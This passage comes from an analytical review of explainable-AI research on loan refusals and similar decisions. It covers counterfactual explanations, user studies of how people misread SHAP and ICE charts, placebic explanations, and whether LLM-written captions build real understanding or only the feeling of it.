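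The network had also learned a racial bias from the data. The counterfactuals for the two Black students in the example involved a higher exam score and being white, while those for the three white students never changed their race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depends on. The woman's loan letter was incomplete in the same way, because it left out her sex.

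Designers often mark some inputs as unchangeable, as in the last row of the table, so that the tool won't recommend impossible changes. This makes the advice more useful but the explanation less complete. If the bank marked race or sex this way, applicants would hear only about things within their control, and might conclude that those things had decided the case. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, which is a partial remedy. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) automated this. If the list is varied, an applicant who cannot change one thing may be able to change another.

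### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that advice on what a rejected applicant should change is useful only if four assumptions hold.

One assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. But people can't increase their income without doing something else, such as changing jobs, getting a raise or working longer hours, and each of these may alter other inputs. Suppose the bank also gave 2 points for every year in the current job, and the applicant had been there for four years and was still 10 points short. A new job paying 10,000 euros more would add 10 points for income but remove the 8 points for time in the job, so the bank would refuse again. Staying another year and getting a raise of 8,000 euros would add the 10 points needed,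 even though the raise is smaller than the one the tool recommended. An applicant who didn't know that time in the job counted could easily take the new job instead.

The advice also relies on the spread of the data to put all inputs on one scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year in a job equivalent to 5,000 dollars of income and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to 10,000. Neither figure has much to do with how hard the applicant would find either change. A better scale would measure the money, effort or time each change requires, but these differ from person to person.

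The tool's recommendations also rest on the assumption that the loan is the only thing at stake. Someone about to move to a job with better health insurance would be foolish to keep their current job just to improve a credit application. A higher income would help in many parts of life, so it might be worth pursuing even if the tool ranks it second.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same, responds in a consistent direction and gives only yes/no answers. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the model may change during the year an applicant might need to save the money. Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the bank must honour even if the model changes. A model may also score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target would lose the benefit. Many lenders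 set an interest rate too, so advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan may not help someone who wants a cheap one.

To meet these assumptions, a tool would have to know which actions are open to this applicant, how long each would take, which other inputs it would affect and what it would cost. It would also have to know about things like an illness, a new baby, an ageing parent or plans to go back to school. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a bank could give advice that respected people's choices only by prying into their lives. People give lawyers private information, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Lenders usually don't, so a lender choosing which interest rate to explain could pick the one most profitable for itself. The researchers suggest exploring a similar duty for lenders, and say lenders should at least disclose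 how they generate their explanations.

Some of the assumptions concern only the model, and the bank can check those without learning more about the applicant. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a card that states the conditions under which the advice holds. The paper's example, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that saving more would also work, that the applicant must not open a checking account in the meantime, and that a change in job or number of dependants could undo the result. Such a card would have warned the applicant with four years in the job, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether saving or earning more was easier.

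### Whether people prefer the smallest change

Researchers built most of these tools without asking the people who would use them. Keane, Kenny and colleagues surveyed 100 methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) and found that researchers had tested only 21% on users, and only 7% against another method. They knew of no study showing which measure of distance matches people's sense of closeness. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is numerically close to one with 2 rooms, but no buyer would find it a sensible alternative. The few direct tests of length, all by one German group, found that people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with only one.

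Later studies have compared the computed measures with people's judgments. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. They then computed seven standard measures for the same explanations, including how many inputs changed and by how much. The measures generally correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the pattern varied by dataset. Combining several measures did not reliably help. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so moderate ones may exist, but a measure that stands in for human judgment ought to correlate strongly with it.

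Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested distance measures on loan refusals. In a pilot, 20 online workers each saw 20 refused applications with two possible routes to approval. One route was closer by the standard measure, and the other was closer when each input was weighted by how hard the researchers thought it would be to change. Participants chose the standard route about 64% of the time, so the researchers' guesses about difficulty predicted their choices less well than no weighting. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less.

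For the main study, the researchers had 41 people choose between pairs of routes to approval in 25 imagined refusals. They used these choices, rather than guesses, to weight each kind of change by how hard each person found it. In a second session, 80% of the time, participants chose the route that fitted their own weights over the one that was closest by the standard measure. Participants also had limits on how much they would or could change. One would not accept any advice to raise a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments, and another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

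This softens the autonomy paradox somewhat, because a bank could ask applicants what they are willing to change without needing to know why. But the first session took about an hour, which is a lot to ask of someone the bank has just rejected, and the participants were only imagining that they had been rejected. Both this study and Liedeker and colleagues' measured what people liked or would choose, and didn't test whether they understood the system better afterwards.

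### Whether people learn from counterfactuals

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) measured both in *Features of Explainability*. They showed 127 people a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender and whether the person had a full stomach. In 40 training cases, participants guessed each result and then saw the right answer. One group also saw a counterfactual (for example, that 3 units rather than 4 would have kept John within the limit), another also saw a cause ("because he drank 4 units") and the third saw only the result. All three groups then predicted 40 new cases without help.

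Over both phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the group without explanations 59.0%. Only the small difference between the first and the last was statistically significant. People rated counterfactual explanations clearly higher than causal ones for both satisfaction and trust, although they did not score significantly better with them. Counterfactual explanations were not rated significantly higher on either measure than results given without an explanation.

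The kind of input also mattered. Participants improved between the two phases on gender and stomach fullness, which each have two possible values, but not on units, weight or time. They improved whichever explanation they saw, so practice seems to be the reason. The result still matters for lenders, because income, savings and debts are all continuous. The team later added a second experiment, bringing the total to more than 330 people, and extended the work again in Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024), *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*. Choudhury and colleagues report that counterfactuals improved people's predictions across the first two experiments, and that people found changes in categories easier to interpret than a mixture of categories and numbers.

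John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, ran the test closest to the loan example. In France, 400 people imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation. Another quarter saw a transparent model, which listed the points for every answer and the pass mark of 210. The rest saw an explanation of a neural network, either as a bar chart of Shapley values or as two counterfactuals. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two factual questions on each of three topics.

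| | No explanation | Points list | Shapley chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels able to understand the algorithm (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knows what counted for and against (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Feels able to change the outcome (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knows which changes would help (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Feels able to predict other cases (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
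| Can predict other cases (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

As their supporters expect, counterfactuals helped people work out what to change, roughly doubling the score to 1.05 out of 2. The Shapley chart made people feel more capable but almost never improved their answers. Still, 1.05 is low, because the counterfactuals had nearly stated the answers. Participants had read that the loan would have been approved for an amount between 3,000 and 4,000 euros, and the correct answer was 3,500 rather than 1,000. Perhaps many couldn't believe that asking for more money would help.

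The last two rows are more worrying because people who saw counterfactuals felt better able to predict other cases than people who saw nothing, but were worse at it. John-Mathews suggests that the explanations drew attention to the loan's size and length and away from everything else. The questions were about property and past loans, which the counterfactuals did not mention, so low scores are unsurprising. Scoring lower than people who saw no explanation is harder to excuse, although "I don't know" counted as wrong, and some participants may have admitted ignorance where others guessed.

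"Even if" explanations, or semi-factuals, might fill part of this gap because they describe changes that would have made no difference. The refused applicant could learn that even 9,000 euros in savings would not have been enough, since the score would have been 58. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, developed a tool that adds a reason, such as a low income. To find one, the tool changes one input step by step and looks for another whose contribution grows as the first one's shrinks. In a test with 15 people and 32 loan scenarios, participants judged the version with the added reason more useful in 69% of choices about approved loans and 80% about refused ones. A second test, with 15 different people, compared semi-factuals without added reasons that the tool had scored as good or bad. Participants picked the good ones 69% and 81% of the time, respectively.

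These results measure only preference, and nobody had to predict a decision or answer a question about the model. The first test also had no version with an uninformative reason added, so it can't show whether people valued the reason's content or just liked being given a reason.

### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues argue that a network with millions of parameters may be impossible to explain to a layperson, and that a refused applicant is better served by a short counterfactual statement that helps them understand the decision, contest it or do better next time. They never claimed that counterfactuals would teach people how a model works. This approach also lets the bank keep its model secret.

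The tests best support the practical benefit of counterfactuals. People who received them knew more about what to change than people who received a Shapley chart or nothing, but less than people who saw the points list. Where a bank can use a simple model, publishing its rules therefore looks like the better choice. The evidence that counterfactuals help people understand a decision is weaker, with a gain of under five percentage points in one experiment and no significant gain in the other. None of these studies followed real applicants to find out whether they took the advice and got the loan. Barocas and colleagues asked for that kind of record in 2019.

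Keeping the bank's rule secret is harder to reconcile with giving applicants useful explanations. A single counterfactual reveals little about the rule, which protects the bank but also helps explain why people generalise from it so poorly. Offering several options reveals more. If a refused applicant learns that either 10,000 euros more income or 5,000 euros more savings would be just enough, and knows that the score is a weighted sum of the two, the applicant can work out the entire rule, which is that income plus twice savings must reach 60,000 euros. Real models have more inputs and would take many more questions to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect the risk to discourage firms from letting applicants explore their options freely.

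## What applicants and data scientists read into explanations

In the French loan experiment, people who saw counterfactuals were worse at predicting other cases than people who got no explanation. They may have assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the ones that mattered most, which a counterfactual doesn't show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed people about such inferences and then tested a way to correct them.

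### Four questions about one refusal

The researchers trained a neural network on home-equity credit data and presented it as a system that decides on requests to raise a credit card limit. The network used six inputs, such as the number of loans and the share of payments made on time, and gave each applicant a score out of 100. Nine people with no training in machine learning studied the case of an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31 and needed 50.

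They saw three explanations, one at a time: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how one applicant's score would change if a single input changed. The tool runs the model on a range of values for that input, keeping the other inputs fixed, and joins the scores into a line. The bank's refused applicant has an income of 40, so the savings curve would be a straight line that starts at a score of 40 with no savings and reaches the pass mark of 60 at savings of 10.

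Participants answered the same four questions from each explanation alone. No explanation contained enough information to answer all four. Where the information for a question was missing, the table gives the number of people who inferred an answer from the explanation anyway.

| Question | Attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs had the biggest impact on the score? | Can answer | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
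| Did this input's current value help or hurt? | Can answer | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Can answer |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 of 9 | Can answer | Can answer |

Four people thought that if an input had contributed negatively, raising it would raise the score. That happens to be true of income and savings in the bank's formula, but it would be false for debts. If the bank took off a point for every thousand euros owed, someone who owed 20,000 euros when the average was 10,000 would get −10 for debts, and borrowing more would lower their score further.

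Seven people thought the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones. In the loan example, a tool that measures changes in plain euros recommends saving another 5,000 euros, but income is the main reason for the refusal when the comparison is with all applicants.

Everyone ranked the inputs by the shape or steepness of their ICE curves. The bank's savings curve is twice as steep as its income curve, but the refused applicant lost 10 points on income and only 6 on savings compared with the average applicant. A steep curve shows that changing an input would have a large effect, not that its current value contributed a lot.

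All nine also assumed that another applicant's curves would have the same shape as Alex's. Suppose again that the bank gives a 10-point bonus to anyone with an income of at least 45 and savings of at least 8. The income curve of someone with savings of 10 would jump at 45, while the refused applicant's would not.

These guesses are reasonable, and some will often be right, but people treated them as something the explanation had shown. It can also be hard to say exactly what an explanation can show. Xuan and colleagues consider the curves able to show what Alex could change, and all nine participants answered that question by adding the effects from several curves. Adding them works only if the inputs don't interact. With the bonus, raising the refused applicant's income to 45 adds 5 points and raising savings to 8 adds 6, but doing both adds 21.

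### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". The term comes from software development, where a leaky abstraction is a simplification that hides details its users sometimes need. An explanation hides most of how a tool produced it. This does no harm when people ask a question within its scope, but for other questions they would need the hidden details to know that the explanation can't answer them. Participants didn't have those details, so they made their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

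Leakiness therefore depends on the question as well as the explanation. An attribution reliably shows what counted against Alex, but it is a leaky guide to what Alex should do next. Every explanation has a limited scope, so having one is not a fault in itself.

The researchers gave people more information in two ways, but this didn't correct their mistakes, which suggests that a lack of information wasn't the only cause. They first put all three explanations side by side in a dashboard, so that every question had an answer on the screen. But people tended to choose the explanation they found clearest and use it for every question. One participant had used the curves to rank the inputs, and when the attribution seemed to match that ranking, took this as confirmation that curves can be read that way. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution and relied on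 the curves alone.

The researchers then offered participants an ordinary chatbot that matched each question to a suitable explanation and displayed it. Participants got the right information more easily, but the chatbot never told them why the explanation they had started with couldn't provide it. After reading about attributions, one participant still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another still wanted to get the ranking from the curves, because they showed the effects of changes as well as the current position.

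Nine interviews can show that people reason like this, but not how many do. The researchers stopped at nine because the later interviews added little new.

### Telling people what an explanation cannot answer

Research on learning suggests that people often keep a misconception after hearing the correct information. They are more likely to give it up if someone names the mistake, explains why it is wrong and offers something to replace it. The Explanation Navigator, a chatbot, takes this approach. If someone looking at ICE curves asks which input mattered most, it replies that each curve varies one input while the others stay fixed, so the curves can't rank the inputs. It then displays an attribution and explains why that answers the question.

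A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies, using the researchers' notes on the purpose, workings and limits of each explanation. Ordinary code produces the charts. In a check of 100 questions, the model chose the right tool for 83.

The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people. About half saw attributions and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group got only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group used a restricted chatbot that stated the explanation's limits when a question went beyond them. A third group used the full Navigator, which also supplied a suitable second explanation. The chatbot groups practised on two sample applicants. Everyone then worked without a chatbot to answer ten questions about two new applicants. Participants could answer four of the questions from the explanation. For the other six, the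 correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation alone | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Attribution, four questions within scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attribution, six questions beyond scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
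| ICE curves, six questions beyond scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For attributions, the overall scores are given as 49.3% for the explanation alone and 76.0% for the full Navigator, but the separate scores work out to about 44% and 72%. The gain is about 27 points either way.

Without help, people recognised fewer than a third of the questions that an attribution couldn't answer, and about a sixth of those that the curves couldn't answer. Telling them the limits helped considerably, and adding a second explanation helped further. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation makes the limits of the first clearer by contrast. It also gives people the information they were looking for, so they have less reason to infer an answer from the wrong chart.

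People's ratings gave a different impression. The three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanation to understand. Among people who saw attributions, those who were only told about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those who had no chatbot, even though both groups saw the same kind of chart. A lender that judged its letters by customer satisfaction might conclude that stating the limits had made the letters worse.

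The test favoured the chatbot groups in some ways. "Cannot tell" was the correct answer to six of the ten questions, so someone who chose it every time would have scored 60%, more than either group that saw only the explanation. But that person would have got every question within scope wrong, whereas the Navigator group got 80% of them right for attributions, so people had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart, at least to some extent.

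A more serious concern is that the chatbot groups got practice for this particular test. They were told to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, and one of the questions suggested to them, whether the chart also applied to other applicants, was later on the test. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the people who had only the explanation. The extra time and the hints probably account for some of their advantage.

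The comparison between the two chatbot groups is fairer, because both got the same instructions and spent almost the same time. The second explanation helped people recognize questions beyond scope, with improvements of 16 points for attributions and 26 for curves. This is the experiment's best-supported result. Every group that got a second explanation also heard about the limits of the first, so the evidence that an ordinary chatbot fails to correct these mistakes still comes from the nine interviews.

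Everyone took the test right after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether people retain what they learned. Even that soon after practicing, people who had used the full Navigator missed more than a third of the questions beyond scope.

### Clear explanations and confident mistakes

The "cannot tell" option comes from earlier research by an overlapping team. In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023) proposed that understanding an explanation should include knowing what information it lacks, which they called "known unknowns".

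In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) then tested this with 200 people in the UK, using predictions of chronic disease risk. They chose models simple enough to read directly, so every explanation was faithful and any misunderstanding had to come from how people read it. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each, only one of which the explanation could settle. For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk.

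People found it easiest to extract the right information from the bar chart and from a map of how two measurements together changed the prediction, but they also read the most into these two. Participants who claimed to know something that an explanation didn't show were more confident than those who correctly answered that they couldn't tell. Designers who make an explanation clearer may also make people less alert to what is missing.

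### Data scientists make similar mistakes

Training in machine learning only partly protects people from misreading explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists and other machine learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), a readable model that calculates a separate effect for each input and adds the effects up.

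The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, to imitate a clumsy way of filling in missing values. The model then learned that being 38 goes with a high income, and the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. One participant saw the spike, wasn't sure of the reason, and still decided it "makes sense".

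On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some didn't fully understand the numbers but trusted the tools because the tools were public and popular.

The participants who accepted the spike also misjudged the chart's scope, treating a description of the model as evidence that the model was sound. The chart correctly showed that the model favoured people aged 38, but it couldn't show whether there was a good reason to favour them.

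Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, asking what the score axis on each chart represented. Only 5.6% could describe it accurately for charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% for charts that showed the whole model. About half misunderstood it completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions.

About half the participants saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and were about as willing to put the model into use. One of them looked at an altered chart and came up with a plausible story about why an educated, married person would have a high income.

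People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. GAM users also read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did.

The survey is several years old, and its participants saw prepared charts rather than exploring the data themselves. Someone can also use a chart sensibly without being able to define its axis. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble separating a general grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores.

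### When the feeling of understanding fades

The loan-risk study that found an illusion of explanatory depth with SHAP also recorded when participants' confidence fell. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports how participants rated their understanding at each stage, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Moderated sessions (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
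|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the moderated sessions, people rated their understanding lower as soon as they had to put it into words. Online participants spent less than half as long exploring the explanations. Their confidence fell only when they saw their results, not when they wrote or answered the questions, and it ended up lower than before they had seen any explanations.

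The participants had been too confident. The moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. The study had no group that took the test without explanations, so it can't show how much the SHAP values helped. It does suggest that asking people whether they understand an explanation right after they read it measures their confidence at its highest.

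### How people use the numbers in an attribution

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use these explanations. They asked 20 students to think aloud while guessing a model's output, such as which of two quality labels it had given a wine. Some explanations were full attributions, with bars pointing towards one label or the other. Others were simpler importance scores, which showed how strongly each input had supported the model's output without revealing what that output was.

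With full attributions, everyone roughly added up the bars on each side and chose the label with more support. With importance scores, people had to work out the direction of each bar. Some remembered from earlier examples which way each input tended to point, then added up the bars as before. Others looked at the inputs with the longest bars and tried to recall a similar wine. A few looked only for patterns in the lengths of the bars and ignored the wine's values, which is a mistake because an input's importance depends on its value. Some got confused, gave up on the explanation and watched a few inputs that seemed to matter in general.

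The researchers turned these strategies into CoAX, a computer model of how people reason with explanations. When a strategy relies on memory, CoAX gives each remembered case a weight:

weight = e^(−αd) / √t

Here d is the distance between the remembered case and the new one, t is the time since the person saw the remembered case, and α is how sharply the person distinguishes between cases. The probability of choosing a label is that label's share of the total weight. Suppose someone remembers one approved and one refused applicant who resemble the new applicant equally, but saw the approved one four times as long ago. The approved case counts half as much, so the simulated person predicts a refusal with probability 2/3. CoAX also drops memories that have faded below a threshold.

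The team then collected guesses from 335 people online and worked out which strategy best matched each person's answers. When the explanation used importance scores, 37–39% of people added up the bars, depending on the dataset. Another 22–35% appeared to ignore the explanation and rely on a few favourite inputs. Adding up the bars was the most accurate strategy, and ignoring the explanation was the least accurate.

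This helps explain why the format of an explanation matters. Leaving out the directions makes a chart simpler, but readers then have to remember them, and many don't. The result also suggests that people can learn from explanations, since those who had practised with either kind generally still predicted better without them than people who had never seen one. Scores with full attributions on the screen are less impressive, because adding up the bars nearly gives away the answer.

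CoAX infers people's strategies from their answers, so some of the matches may be wrong. It predicted individual choices better than three standard machine learning models on one measure of fit, but two of the three did better for full attributions on another measure, which penalises models for having more adjustable parameters. Random guessing was the best match for about 14% of participants. The researchers also excluded 165 people, roughly a third of those who tried, for failing questions about how to read the display, whereas a bank has to explain its refusals to everyone it turns down.

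## Explanations that satisfy people without informing them

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the recipient no new information. The explanations in the previous studies all contained information, even when people misread it. The bank could write to its refused applicant, "We turned down your application because it did not qualify for approval." That is true and faithful to the formula, but a refused applicant already knows it. It would be news to someone who thought the application was still under review, so whether an explanation is placebic depends partly on who reads it.

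### The photocopier experiment

The term "placebic" comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which tested whether people attend to the reasons that others give them. At a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"). The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

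| Share who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request out of habit when agreeing is a minor inconvenience, and start to consider its content when the inconvenience is greater.

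Popular accounts often leave out the large favours. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticises a business book that presented "because" as a magic word based on this experiment. The result for small favours rests on 14 out of 15 people agreeing rather than 9 out of 15. Gelman puts the difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, which makes it very imprecise. The evidence that small and large favours differ is weaker still, because that estimate is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19.

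Gelman also found a partial 1985 replication by Folkes, whose photocopier experiments did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. But Folkes used different wordings, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

Even taken at face value, the experiment gives no reason to expect that loan applicants will accept an empty explanation for a refusal, because a refusal matters a lot to them. The experiment also measured only whether people did a favour. AI researchers have mainly used its idea of giving one group an empty explanation for comparison.

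### Advice on when to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used this idea to test whether satisfaction ratings differ between informative explanations and empty ones. The study divided 189 people in the United States into three groups of 63 and asked them to decide when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming later means larger monthly payments but fewer of them. Each scenario gave the marital status, age, lifespan and basic benefit of one person or a married couple.

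Participants first practised on ten scenarios. After each one, everyone saw the best age for claiming, according to a public calculator, and how many years off their own answer was. Two of the three groups also got a message from an "AI agent", which the researchers had written. For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic message was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The informative message began "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later" and added that waiting would increase the monthly payments. Only the informative message gave participants a rule they could apply to someone else.

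The messages stopped for the ten test scenarios, in which participants chose 18 claiming ages and earned a bonus for accuracy.

| Average error per choice | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 years | 3.36 years | 2.95 years |
| Test | 2.87 years | 3.05 years | 2.52 years |

The informative group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group. Its errors were also about a third of a year smaller than those of the group with no explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The informative group earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The bonus for each choice fell by a quarter for every year of error, so an error of four years or more earned nothing. The informative messages may have helped people get more answers nearly right without preventing the worst mistakes.

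After the test, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The finding that both kinds of message were equally satisfying is based on one of three ratings, satisfaction with the agent. Shymanski and colleagues treated any difference under half a point as negligible, and the difference in this rating narrowly passed their statistical test for being that small (p = 0.048). Two of the three statements in this rating were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent."

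Participants also rated explanatory power, using statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." The informative messages scored somewhat higher, but it was unclear from the data whether the difference was real or negligible. The same was true of satisfaction with the practice section. Asking people whether an explanation helped them may therefore work better than asking whether they enjoyed it, but the evidence from this experiment is inconclusive.

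People with smaller errors also tended to rate the practice section and the explanatory power higher (correlations with error of −0.39 and −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error. But participants had seen their errors and bonuses during the test, before giving any ratings. They may have judged the explanations by how well they had done, much as people in the loan-risk study lost confidence after seeing their scores.

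### The chess puzzles

In a similar earlier experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen taught online workers two chess tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (attacking a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one). When participants made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group also got a placebic message, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and another got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

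Participants then solved up to five test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Someone who needed 2 moves and 50 seconds would score 0.1. The informative group averaged 0.129, the group with no explanation 0.110 and the placebic group 0.102. As in the Social Security experiment, the informative group did significantly better than the placebic group, but not significantly better than the group with no explanation. The placebic group had done well in practice, averaging 0.130, but its score fell the most once the help stopped. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty messages made people overconfident, but the study did not measure confidence.

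This study is the weaker of the two. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants had not finished the puzzle, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They wanted to exclude people who weren't trying, but someone who tried hard and learned nothing might also fail to finish, so the filter may have removed some of the failures the test was meant to detect. Only 70 people remained, with 20 to 25 in each group.

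Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 30 people in each, this is weak evidence that the messages were equally satisfying. The group without explanations was, if anything, the most satisfied, although the team had expected almost any explanation to please people more than none. The screen blurred whenever a message appeared, which may have annoyed the groups that received explanations. The Social Security experiment also found no gain in satisfaction from explanations.

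Placebic explanations have had more effect in some other studies. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study of a food recommendation app in which placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones did. In another, they raised trust only when people believed a human had written them. So the claim that any explanation will satisfy people has little support. There is better support for the finding that ratings can fail to reflect a difference in content that shows up in a test.

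### Adding text to explanation pictures

Language models can now write a fluent explanation to go with any chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people saw seven pictures explaining AI predictions, including a SHAP chart for a patient's risk of death and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. They saw each picture once on its own and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

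These texts told people what the colours meant and how to apply them to the case, so they were not placebic. The circuit-board text also said that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could increase readers' trust even if they learned nothing about the picture.

Participants didn't have to answer any questions about the models, and no group saw an equally long but uninformative text. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the explanation's content rather than its mere presence. The researchers acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or only given them the illusion of it.

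The time people spent on each page suggests that many did not read the text closely. The circuit-board text is about 200 words long, which would take most people most of a minute to read. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including time spent entering ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds for the picture alone. Yet this text produced the largest gain in felt understanding, at 0.53 points. In an earlier run with 63 people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, the median time across all pages nearly doubled when the text was present, from 21 to 41 seconds, but the gain in felt understanding was only slightly larger than in the main study (0.43 points against 0.35).

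The short reading times make it risky to treat the ratings as evidence that people took in the explanation. They don't prove that the gain was an illusion, though, because people may have skimmed the text for the one sentence they needed, such as the meaning of yellow and blue.

The result for trust is also less secure than the result for understanding. Everyone eventually saw both versions and may have rated one against the other. In the first half of each session, before anyone had seen both, the gain in felt understanding was still 0.35 points, but the gain in trust shrank to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. This comparison had much less data, however, and could easily have missed a modest effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) checked people's judgments against the facts and found that a model's written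 case for an answer led them to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

### When ratings choose the tool

Suppose the bank tests two refusal letters, one placebic and one that lists the points lost on income and savings, and applicants rate them equally. The placebic letter is more practical for the bank because the same sentence fits every refusal, never contains a wrong number and reveals nothing about the formula. If the bank judges the letters only by ratings, these advantages are enough reason to choose the uninformative one.

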